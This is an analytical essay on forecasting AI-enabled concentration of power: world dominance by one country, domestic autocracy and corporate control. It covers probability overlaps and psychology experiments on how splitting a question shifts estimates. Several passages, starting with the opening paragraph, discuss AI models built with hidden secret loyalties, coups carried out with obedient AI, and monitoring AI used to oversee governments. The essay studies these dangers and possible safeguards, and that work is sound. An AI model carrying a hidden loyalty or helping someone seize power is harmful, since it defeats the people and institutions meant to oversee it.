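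States can use force against companies, and *The Digital Gorilla* lists bans, export controls, nationalisation and kill switches among their tools for controlling AI. A company might try to counter this by building secret loyalties into military AI, but Davidson sees serious technical obstacles. A better test might reveal the loyalty years later, and an automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, many designed or reviewed by other contractors. However, force is less useful to a state that depends on the company. Soldiers could occupy the company's headquarters, but the government might still need the company's AI to pay them.

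### How eight factors affect each outcome

Each row of the table holds other conditions constant. Most entries rest on arguments about future AI that nobody has yet been able to test.

| Risk factor | Interstate dominance | Domestic autocracy | Corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national lead in AI | Raises it, because other countries may be unable to catch up or deter the leader | No direct effect, because what matters is who controls the AI within the country | No direct effect, because the state may still control its companies |
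| One company's lead over domestic rivals | Raises it slightly, because less competition means fewer cheap sales abroad | Raises it, because no other developer can reliably check for secret loyalties | Raises it, because the state has no equally good supplier |
| Merging AI projects under the state | Could raise or lower it, because pooled resources may widen the lead but rivals may speed up | Raises it, unless strong checks stop officials gaining exclusive access | Lowers it, unless company executives end up running the project |
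| Government oversight of developers | No direct effect, because it mainly changes who holds power within the country | Lowers it if several branches share oversight, but can raise it if the executive alone has it | Lowers it, because companies find it harder to hide what they are doing |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | No direct effect, because a country can dominate others without breaking its own laws | Lowers it, unless the ruler can change the law first | Lowers the risk of an illegal takeover, but has no effect on lawful dependence |
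| Wide sale of AI abroad | Lowers it if buyers learn to make the technology, but raises it if they come to depend on the seller's country | Raises it in buying countries whose rulers use the AI for repression | Raises it in countries that rely on one foreign company |
| Open model weights | Lowers it, if other countries have enough computing power to run the models | Lowers it by reducing exclusive access, but raises it by giving rulers AI that no supplier can withdraw | Lowers it, because governments can switch more easily |
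| AI companies replacing workers as the main source of tax | No direct effect, because it does not change the gap between countries | Raises it, because the ruler depends less on citizens | Raises it, because the state depends more on the companies |

### Factors whose effect can reverse

80,000 Hours fears that government oversight could help officials seize power. How much it would help them depends on who does the overseeing. If inspectors report only to the president, the president learns about powerful unreleased models before anyone else and may be able to demand access to them. If they also report to legislators from every major party, the company and the president find it harder to act in secret. Forethought therefore recommends that the executive and the legislature each have enough technical expertise to examine AI projects. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes automatic end dates for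 emergency AI systems and independent boards that can withdraw their authorisation.

Weak oversight does not protect anyone from the executive either. In 2025, Davidson thought that little constrained AI companies and that nothing clearly stopped a president from demanding AI without safeguards. A few companies negotiating separately with the government might find it hard to refuse such a demand.

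AI that refuses unlawful orders could replace some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide today. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to follow the law, but say this would leave gaps. Giving an AI system a hidden loyalty may not itself be illegal, for example, so developers would need a separate rule against it. And if a ruler had already captured the legislature, AI that followed the law would enforce whatever the ruler's party passed.

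Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised the opposite concern, that an automated army that always upheld the law might make illegal separations like the American colonies' break from Britain impossible. Davidson agreed that countries will have to decide in advance what their AI should do in a constitutional crisis, whereas today people settle that through a struggle with each other.

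Barak thinks that relying on AI to refuse to help with a power grab is "doomed to fail". A human official can read the news and talk to the neighbours, but an AI system in a classified facility may have too little information to recognise a power grab. Armed forces will also want systems that behave predictably in wartime, and will press developers for versions that refuse less. Barak would instead use AI to monitor government. It can read huge numbers of documents, and because its memory can then be erased, overseers could let it see secrets they would not show a human inspector. This approach makes oversight more important than the AI's own character, but leaves the problem of who receives the monitor's reports.

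Selling AI abroad also has a mixed effect on dominance. The White House treats technology exports as a way to establish "global dominance", while Forethought expects foreign sales to make dominance harder by spreading technology. Both could be right, but about different kinds of sale. A foreign manufacturer that uses American AI to design its own machines may eventually compete with the United States, whereas a foreign ministry that rents a finished service may only become more dependent on that service. Price matters too, because companies competing for foreign customers leave them with more of the gains than a monopolist would.

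Open weights remove some of that dependence, since a buyer can keep running a model after its developer stops selling it. In the Leicht interview, 80,000 Hours discusses the objection that releasing an open model four months after a frontier one would undercut the companies that sell frontier models. Undercutting them would make corporate control less likely, but terrorists and hostile governments would also get the model. Open weights would also weaken one limit on rulers, because a government that downloads a model avoids the terms of service that it would have to accept from a company and couldn't change on its own. Ordinary users may gain little if they can't afford the computing power to run the model well.

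Barak describes choices like these as a trade-off between control and distribution. Control means restricting access to frontier models, research and open weights, which may help prevent catastrophic misuse. Distribution means wide access to AI and more openness about how companies and governments use it, which helps prevent a few people from taking power. Barak rejects both extremes and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

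In the essay, Barak wants ordinary citizens, journalists and oversight bodies in the United States to have strong AI. Barak also wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China, and accepts that export controls can gain some time. These positions are consistent, because wide access at home guards against domestic autocracy and corporate control, while a lead over China guards against dominance by an authoritarian country. But a policy that achieved both could make American dominance more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those in power accountable.

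### One state-led project or several companies

Some proposals would merge the frontier developers of the United States and its allies into a single state-led project. Supporters expect this to end the race between Western companies, which would leave more time for safety work. A single project might also protect its models better against theft and combine the companies' computing power to extend the lead over China.

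Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits would be large. Regulation could slow a race between several companies, and the government could help all of them with security. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based. The merged project could also become slow and bureaucratic. Merging could therefore increase or reduce the American lead, making interstate dominance more or less likely.

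They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power within the United States. It would leave no rival developers with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI. The project would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since there is only one president. The coup report adds that the government and the army would depend on a single supplier, so a secret loyalty or security flaw could affect all their systems at once.

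Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that a very carefully designed project could make a coup less likely than it was in 2025, because existing protections were so poor. In one possible design, suggested in Forethought's paper on the subject, the project would only train and safety-test models, and would have to share them with private companies that adapted them and competed to sell them. The law could also restrict the project's political lobbying and its investments in media companies. The coup report also proposes supervision by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries.

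Davidson still expects several regulated projects to be safer than a single project, even a well-designed one. Two developers can inspect each other's systems for secret loyalties, and an army can use one company's AI to shut down a machine controlled by the other company's AI. Competition also gives companies a commercial reason to keep selling access, whereas officials could change a single project's access rules whenever they found them inconvenient. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen any plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful.

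Hadshar and Davidson accept that a government that could not design a safe single project might also regulate several companies badly, so the alternative to a bad merger could be badly regulated competition. They think how well each arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

News of a merger should usually lower a forecaster's estimate for corporate control, unless company executives end up in charge. How the estimate for domestic autocracy changes should depend on the merged project's rules, especially on whether anyone outside the executive branch can use and inspect its best systems.

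## How combining the outcomes changes a probability

A pooled estimate gives one probability for power concentration without specifying the outcome, which makes news of a merger hard to apply. Separate estimates give each outcome its own probability and state how much the outcomes overlap. Readers can use these figures to calculate a pooled estimate, but cannot recover them from it.

### The range of possible totals

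Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives interstate dominance a probability of 10%, domestic autocracy 6% and corporate control 4%. The probability that at least one of them happens must be at least 10%, because interstate dominance alone is that likely. It can't be more than 20%, the sum of the three, because that sum already includes every future in which any of them happens.

The total is 10% if autocracy and corporate control only ever happen alongside dominance, and 20% if no two outcomes ever happen together. For anything in between, the forecaster needs the inclusion-exclusion formula, where D is interstate dominance, A is domestic autocracy and C is corporate control:

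P(D or A or C) = P(D) + P(A) + P(C) − P(D and A) − P(D and C) − P(A and C) + P(D and A and C)

The first three terms count a future with exactly two outcomes twice, so the formula subtracts the probability of each pair once. The first three terms count a future with all three outcomes three times, and the pair terms subtract it three times, so the last term adds it back.

Suppose the forecaster gives 3% to dominance and autocracy both happening, 2% to dominance and corporate control, and 1% to autocracy and corporate control. Each of these includes a 1% chance that all three happen. The probability of at least one outcome is then 20% − 6% + 1%, or 15%. A shortcut is to treat the outcomes as independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change the probabilities of the others. Here it gives about 19%, which is too high because it leaves out most of the overlap.

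The same 15% could come from different beliefs. One person might give each outcome 5% and think no two could happen together. Another might give each outcome 15% and think either all three will happen or none will.

### How one number can hide a disagreement

In an example with invented numbers, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both report a 15% probability of AI power concentration. Both assign any mixed case to a single outcome, so their probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 15%. Ana worries mainly about corporate control, and Ben about domestic autocracy. The government then takes over the country's AI labs. Ana and Ben agree that this multiplies the probability of domestic autocracy by 1.5 and the probability of corporate control by 0.25, and that it doesn't affect interstate dominance.

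| Outcome | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | 12% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Domestic autocracy | 2% | 3% | 12% | 18% |
| Interstate dominance | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 15% | 7% | 15% | 19.5% |

Ana and Ben agree about the effects of the news, but their totals move in opposite directions because they already disagreed about which outcome was likely. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this for a disagreement about the news. With these multipliers, the total rises only for people who thought autocracy was more than one and a half times as likely as corporate control.

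Averaging would again hide the disagreement. The average of their totals falls only from 15% to 13.25%, so a survey that published just that figure would make it seem that the takeover hardly mattered. But their average rises from 7% to 10.5% for autocracy and falls from 7% to 1.75% for corporate control.

They would also advise a government differently. If both wanted to minimise the total, Ana would support the takeover and Ben would oppose it, even though they seemed to agree about the size of the risk before the news.

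### When one outcome makes another more likely

Ana and Ben could add their probabilities because they never counted a case twice. Adding gives the wrong total when one outcome tends to bring another with it. The forecaster then needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened.

In another invented example, the country that leads in AI has a 10% chance of becoming an autocracy. Its chance of dominating the world is 40% if it becomes an autocracy and 5% if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 futures, the leading country becomes an autocracy in 100 and dominates the world in 40 of those. It dominates the world in 45 of the other 900. In total, it dominates the world in 85 futures, or 8.5%.

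Autocracy happens in 100 futures and dominance alone in another 45, so at least one of the two outcomes happens in 145 futures, or 14.5%. Adding the 10% for autocracy to the 8.5% for dominance would give 18.5%, which is too high because it counts the 40 futures with both outcomes twice.

The probability also depends on which outcome is taken as given. Of the futures with an autocracy, 40% also have dominance, but 47% of the futures with dominance also have an autocracy (40 out of 85). Evidence for one percentage is not necessarily evidence for the other.

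If autocracy causes dominance, preventing autocracy also makes dominance less likely. Halving the chance of autocracy to 5% would cut the chance of dominance from 8.5% to 6.75%. But the two outcomes can be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, and autocracy and dominance each have a 30% chance if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each outcome then has a 10% chance overall, and both happen in 2% of futures, twice as often as if they were independent. Learning that an autocracy had arisen would double the probability of dominance to 20%, because it would be evidence of an intelligence explosion. But preventing the autocracy would not make dominance less likely if the explosion still happened.

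### From a coup to world dominance

Davidson thinks there is a causal link. In an AXRP interview, he told Daniel Filan that the United States is unlikely to dominate the rest of the world completely as long as power inside it remains divided. Many influential groups there believe in democracy or trade, or feel friendly towards countries such as Britain, and would not want to dominate other countries. Competition between American companies would also keep AI cheap for foreign buyers, whereas a dictator could order the companies to charge extortionate prices and ignore everyone else's objections. Davidson also agreed with Filan that someone who stages a coup is probably more aggressive than most people.

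A coup could also produce the concerted effort that Forethought thinks a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world. The new rulers could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and then block foreign sales.

Filan suggested that dictatorship might weaken a country, since spreading power generally seems to make things run better. Davidson replied that a ruler might keep free markets and put loyal AI systems in charge of the important decisions, but admitted not having thought much about whether this would work.

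These arguments are good reasons to give dominance a higher probability after a coup than without one, but they are much less useful for deciding how large the difference should be. RAND describes two views of an early lead in AGI. On one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. On the other, AGI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. If the first view is right, a dictator could completely control the leading country and still run out of time to dominate the others.

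Other countries might try to remove the dictator before that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson called this one of the less convincing objections to the idea of an AI-enabled power grab. Outsiders rarely manage to restore democracy after a coup even in weak countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States would be far harder to coerce. But a foreign government can avoid being dominated without removing the dictator if it can refuse the dictator's demands, and a nuclear deterrent that still worked might be enough for that.

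Davidson has also suggested that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the leading AI country. This supports a high probability that any world dictator will have started with a coup. It doesn't show that most coups in the leading country would lead to world dominance, because some dictators might be content to rule at home.

A bloc of the United States and its allies could also achieve dominance without autocracy. Suppose this possibility raises the chance of dominance given no autocracy from 5% to 20% in the invented example. The overall chance of dominance is then 22%, and the leading country is an autocracy in only 18% of the futures with dominance. A forecaster who considers such a bloc plausible should therefore expect much of the risk of dominance to remain even if nobody stages a coup.

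### The first AGI project as a world government

In Forethought's argument about world government, the outcomes may occur together. Forethought assumes that developers can make AGI do what they intend. The first project to build AGI then has to decide whose instructions the system will follow when its written principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would control the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

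If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Unless others intervened quickly, the project would be able to decide what happened next for the whole world. It could still give that power away, for instance by publishing its models.

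How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and whether the project needs anything from outsiders during it. Forethought says that nobody currently knows these things, but the evidence doesn't rule out an explosion extreme enough for the argument to work.

It also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A single government has no authority above it, but other countries could demand access to the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A group of governments would be harder to threaten, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain.

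Forethought nevertheless prefers a group of democratic governments, partly because members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. This choice could therefore make dominance by the project more likely and autocracy less likely, and an estimate that pools the two might barely change.

If a private project succeeded, it could combine all three outcomes. An AGI loyal to the chief executive would probably make that person a de facto autocrat. An AGI loyal to the company's formal governance would leave world power largely with the company's biggest shareholders, though the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board. A forecaster who gave this scenario 3% under each of corporate control, autocracy and dominance would have to count that 3% only once in the total.

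### Other combinations

Dominance can also come first, with a country that remains democratic at home causing autocracy elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a podcast interview also released as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson described an American democracy so far ahead of other countries that it instigates coups abroad. It might sell India AI that is secretly loyal to American interests, or give a few Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligence.

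Davidson contrasted this with an America that is less powerful or less inclined to intervene. China's leader might use AI to make his rule permanent, leaving two rival powers and no interstate dominance. If a dominant democratic bloc used its position to contain autocrats, as Amodei hopes, dominance would make autocracy less likely. Whether dominance makes autocracy more or less likely depends on what the dominant country wants, so a forecaster can't assume that the relationship in one scenario holds in the others.

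Companies and political leaders might also seize power together. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that an alliance between a political force and the company running the best AI would have the greatest chance of success, and Davidson agreed. The politicians would bring legitimacy, the company money, and the AI would do the planning. A president could also decline to enforce the law against a company building a private army.

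Such alliances make it risky to add up the probabilities of different routes. On AXRP, Davidson guessed a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and called the number "very made up". He put the chance that a company leader would be willing to do something egregious, such as creating a secretly loyal AI, at about 40%, and the chance that the plan would then work at about 40% too. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he treated as roughly consistent with 10%. He then wondered whether the number should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the executive, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up".

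Adding the two probabilities would be right if no coup could count under both routes. But if each route has a 10% chance, including a 4% chance of a joint coup that counts under both, the chance of a coup by either route is 16% rather than the 20% that adding gives.

### The case for a single category

If the outcomes are so closely linked, separating them may seem artificial. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats concentration of power within and between countries together, and describes an extreme in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power. 80,000 Hours also prefers a broad category, because the same drivers could produce every outcome and each kind of power helps in gaining the others.

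One outcome can also lead to another. Hadshar's scenario for 80,000 Hours, in which oligarchs quietly steer American policy, ends with a handful of people controlling the world's important political decisions. Someone concerned mainly with that result may not mind whether a company, a president or a country took the first step. Separate categories could even distract from such cases if each specialist assumed another was studying them.

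A broad category also allows for uncertainty about who would take power, which separate estimates can obscure. Someone may be fairly confident that advanced AI would let somebody take power but have no idea who. That person could reasonably have more confidence in a total of 15% than in any division of it among the three outcomes.

When one outcome can lead to another, each step needs its own probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of gaining control of the leading AI country's government. If it does, there is a 30% chance that its executives become unchecked rulers, and if that happens, a 40% chance that they go on to dominate the world. The whole chain has a probability of 10% × 30% × 40%, or 1.2%. Someone who defines power concentration as corporate control of the government would report at least 10%, while someone who defines it as world domination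 might report 1.2%, or more if other paths also lead there.

Because the three outcomes share drivers, it makes sense to estimate how likely each one is with and without an intelligence explosion, rather than to combine them into a single number. Evidence about whether an explosion will happen would then change all three estimates together, while evidence about who controls the developer could still move them in different directions.

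A complete set of separate estimates for three outcomes requires seven numbers: one for each outcome, one for each pair and one for all three. Few people have well-founded views about all seven, and dividing an event into parts can introduce its own biases. But a forecaster who can't estimate every overlap can still give the three main probabilities and the range of totals they allow. Those figures would have been enough to reveal the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

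### Which country or countries

Two people can mean the same outcome and still give different probabilities because one is estimating it for a single country and the other for at least one country in the world. Suppose that each of 30 countries has a 2% chance of an AI-enabled coup. If the countries are independent, the chance of at least one coup is about 45%. It could be as low as 2% if the coups all happen together or not at all, or as high as 60% if at most one can happen. Countries that bought their military AI from the same supplier would probably have related risks.

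A forecast about the leading AI country excludes most of these cases. A forecast about the whole world excludes more, because the ruler must also gain power abroad. A high estimate for autocracy somewhere is therefore compatible with a very low one for a world dictatorship.

The location also changes how bad the outcome is, and people can disagree about how much. Davidson told AXRP that someone concerned only with humanity's distant future might care less about a dictator in a weak country, because that dictator would probably never control much of space. It would still be awful for the people living there, and it could be permanent if the dictator made a deal with a stronger power such as the United States.

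### By what date

On the Cognitive Revolution recording, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over 30 years. Ignoring AI, he thought existing political trends would give a risk of around 2%. He gave no number when asked about the next five years.

Spread evenly over the 30 years, the 10% risk would be about 1.7% in any five-year period, but most of it could fall within a few years of AI research being automated, whenever that happens. Davidson's concern about the near term depends on that automation. In the scenario he described, it happens after three years, a few people control superintelligent AI after four, and the danger comes a year later. Two people who agree about the dangers of automating AI research could therefore give very different probabilities for 2035 if one expects it in 2028 and the other in 2050.

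A forecast's deadline can also fall between one outcome and a later one that follows from it. If a dictator took over the leading country in 2039 and needed eight years to dominate the world, only the autocracy would occur by 2045, but a later deadline would include both outcomes. The overlap between the outcomes can therefore grow with the length of the forecast, and an overlap estimated for 2045 may be much too small for 2100.

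Forecasters should also state whether the outcome only has to happen before the deadline or must still be in place on that date. A coup that collapsed after six months would count under the first rule but might not under the second.

### How severe and how lasting

Davidson told AXRP about a military coup in Ghana. Widespread discontent afterward led the government to return to a more democratic system. This counts as a coup but not as the entrenched disempowerment that Stead and Hobbs require. Davidson expects AI to make such reversals less likely, because future rulers would depend less on other people's cooperation than Ghana's did. The share of coups that become permanent could therefore rise even if coups became no more common.

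Each added condition can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged. To use invented numbers, if a coup has a 10% chance of happening, half of all coups last a decade, and 40% of those become irreversible, then the chance of an irreversible coup is 2%. Two people who accepted all these numbers could still report different probabilities of "power concentration" if one counted any coup (10%) and the other counted only irreversible ones (2%).

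The probability also depends on the size of the ruling group being counted. Davidson argued on the Cognitive Revolution recording that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, because ten people have more varied moral views and have to compromise. He thought even a hundred rulers would be pretty bad. A forecaster who counts only one-person rule will give a lower probability for a worse event than one who also counts small groups, so multiplying the first forecaster's probability by the second's estimate of the harm would be a mistake.

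Overlaps can matter more than their probability suggests because they can be more severe. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who dominated the whole world would face no threats from other countries, which removes one of the ways dictatorships end. In the example where autocracy has a 10% chance, it comes with dominance in 4% of futures and without it in 6%. Suppose the autocracy becomes permanent in 60% of the futures with dominance and 20% of those without it. Permanent autocracy then has a 3.6% chance, and two-thirds of that comes from the futures with both outcomes, although they make up only 40% of the futures with an autocracy.

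## Experiments on judging a broad event and its parts

Separate estimates can reveal disagreements that a pooled estimate hides, but splitting a question can also change people's answers. Psychologists have tested this with questions about deaths, diseases and stock prices. None of the experiments described here were about AI power concentration. They suggest which way the form of a question might shift the answers, but not by how much.

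### Why listing the parts raises the total

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Some students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Others judged three parts of the same category, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart disease and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although both groups were judging the same deaths.

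Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so the higher total from the split question was closer to the truth.

In support theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

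Here s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) is the support for its alternative. In an invented example, "power concentration" has a support of 1 and "no power concentration" has 9, so the judged probability of power concentration is 10%. If naming the three outcomes doubles the support for power concentration, the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the question instead listed the ways power could stay dispersed, the 9 might rise to 12, and the probability would fall to about 8%.

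Experts show the same pattern. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which 59 hospital doctors considered the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities totalling 100% to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had three more named diagnoses on their list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The longer list also cut the average for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. Similarly, a survey that named only coups might raise estimates for coups and lower those for companies and foreign powers.

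The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked, but forgetting cannot explain the results of a second experiment. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen. No physician could have forgotten that patients sometimes live for more than ten years. The physicians gave too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about. All four groups also gave estimates above the frequencies reported in the medical literature, so the split questions in this experiment produced answers that were too high.

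The probabilities of the parts can add up to too much even when one person estimates all of them. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people which course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four subjects. Every student had exactly one of these majors, yet only 7 participants gave totals of 100% or less. The questions about the four majors used different students' names, which made the inconsistency harder to notice.

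Totals were highest when the course suited all four majors. News of faster AI progress might have a similar effect, because it makes a dominant country, a dictator and an uncontrollable company all easier to imagine. Some of that rise would be justified, since the three outcomes can happen together, whereas a student could have only one major.

### Exceptions and a rival explanation

People's probability estimates usually add up to about 100% when there are only two possibilities. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same heart patient, one group put the chance of survival in hospital at 78% and another put the chance of death at 21%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% even with two possibilities.

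Naming an example can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. Pneumonia is a fairly unlikely cause of death, and naming it seems to have made death from any disease look less likely. A question about corporate control that gave a company's private army as its example might lower estimates in the same way.

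People sometimes even judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, although it must be at least as likely. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this error to be very common and suggested that people average the two likelihoods. Someone who averages in this way, and thinks autocracy fairly likely and corporate control very unlikely, might give "autocracy or corporate control" a lower probability than autocracy.

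*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) explains inflated totals without support theory. In its model, people reason correctly, but random errors in memory pull their answers towards 50%. If memory misclassifies 5% of cases, a true probability p becomes 0.9p + 5%. A 15% event is then estimated at 18.5%, while three separate parts of 5% are estimated at 9.5% each, or 28.5% in total. If this is right, asking about each part separately would inflate the total even among forecasters who had already thought of every outcome.

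### Drifting towards equal shares

Both the names and the number of categories affect people's estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people begin by giving every category equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

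*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment by Fox and Clemen on members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who study how to make decisions under uncertainty. Members assigned probabilities to five ranges for the society's size in five years. Half of them were given a single range for more than 1,000 members, while the other half were given four ranges above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

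Equal shares would have given 20% and 80%. If each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and the person's real belief, the two medians fit a weight of 25% on equal shares and a real belief of about 9.3%:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 9.3% = 12%

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 9.3% = 27%

People who know more about a subject rely less on splitting probability equally among the categories. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Most of the students knew nothing about the Jakarta index. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when one of four categories covered that range and 75% when three did, exactly what an equal split would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%. Forecasters of AI power concentration know about past coups and monopolies but have never seen an AI-enabled coup, so it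 is hard to say which index is the better comparison.

Listing examples within a category may not be enough to raise its judged probability. In another of Fox and Clemen's experiments, people judged how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would next top a business school ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single category did not raise the probability, but giving each school its own category raised the total. A survey might therefore get a lower total from one question that lists all three kinds of power concentration than from a separate question on each.

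Wording alone can also suggest a partition. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked students how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this and several related experiments with 603 Americans. Their medians for the two wordings of the Sunday question were about 24% and 15%. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and a business question showed no clear effect.

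It is less certain that partitions change what people do. In the original study, 23% of people chose a risky bet under one wording and 11% under another, but Ding and Feldman found no clear difference (21% and 24%). Other experiments found effects beyond probabilities. In one from 1988, business students comparing jobs gave job security a weight of 0.30. Other students, who saw it split into the firm's stability and personal job security, gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. Splitting power concentration into three could similarly increase its share of attention in a ranking of AI risks, even if nobody thought it more likely.

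### When a detailed story seems likelier

Adding a condition to an event can never make it more probable, but people sometimes judge a detailed version of an event more likely than the event itself. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In an example that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

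Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although it was judging a narrower event.

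Two studies found little evidence that people make this error because they misread the question, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, recounts that Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians a medical version of the test and asked 62 of them whether they had assumed that the symptom in the question was the patient's only one. Sixty said they had not. Chandrashekar, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, tested 1,032 people and found no support for ambiguous wording as the explanation. They reproduced the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James.

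The 80,000 Hours scenario about Apex AI, with its nine-seat council and blocked merger, describes one way a company could come to control a government. It therefore can't be more likely than the broad event of a company gaining such control, though it might seem so. If a story shows readers a possibility they had missed, they should raise their estimate for the broad event and keep it at least as high as their estimate for the story.

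### Three ways of asking about the same belief

Suppose a forecaster believes that each of the three outcomes has a 5% chance and that no two can happen together, so the chance of at least one is 15%. The table shows the answers this person would give if they put 25% weight on equal shares, the weight that fits the Decision Analysis Society experiment.

| Form of the question | Equal shares would give | Total from the answers |
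|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about power concentration | 50% | 24% |
| One list with the three outcomes and "none of these" | 75% for the three outcomes together | 30% |
| Three separate yes-or-no questions | 50% for each outcome | 49% |

The real differences could be much smaller. People may not start from 50% when an event seems very unlikely, and Ding and Feldman's results suggest that the pull is often weak. The table also assumes that the forecaster has thought of every outcome. Someone who forgot about corporate control when answering the pooled question would have an underlying belief of 10% rather than 15%, and might give a lower answer than the table shows.

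A survey can't detect inflation just by comparing the sum of the three answers with the pooled answer, because overlap between the outcomes also raises the sum.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Forecasters can check their answers for consistency if they estimate both the broad event and its three parts. The probability of the broad event should lie between the highest of the three separate probabilities and their sum. If it falls outside that range, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the forecaster can revise them. The check can't identify which answer is wrong, and answers that pass it may still be biased.

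Asking for the probabilities that something will and won't happen is a weaker check. Ding and Feldman's participants mostly gave pairs that added up to about 100%, even on questions where the wording had shifted their answers.

Varying the partition is more informative, since this is how Fox and Clemen measured the bias. A survey could randomly assign respondents to one pooled category, the three outcomes, or a list that splits domestic autocracy into coups and gradual erosion. If the total probability given to autocracy rose when it was split in two, the researchers could estimate how strongly respondents were drawn toward giving each category an equal share.

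They could also correct for it. Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, designed a method using a model in which each answer mixes a person's support for an event with a prior belief that all outcomes are equally likely. In such a model, the prior adds the same amount to every yes-or-no answer, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it. If the prior has a 25% weight, someone who believes that dominance has a 10% chance would answer 20%, and someone who believes that "dominance or autocracy" has a 13% chance would answer 22.25%. Dividing the 2.25-point difference by 0.75 gives the correct 3% for autocracy without dominance. Clemen and Ulu studied continuous quantities such as prices, so the method would need testing on political outcomes.

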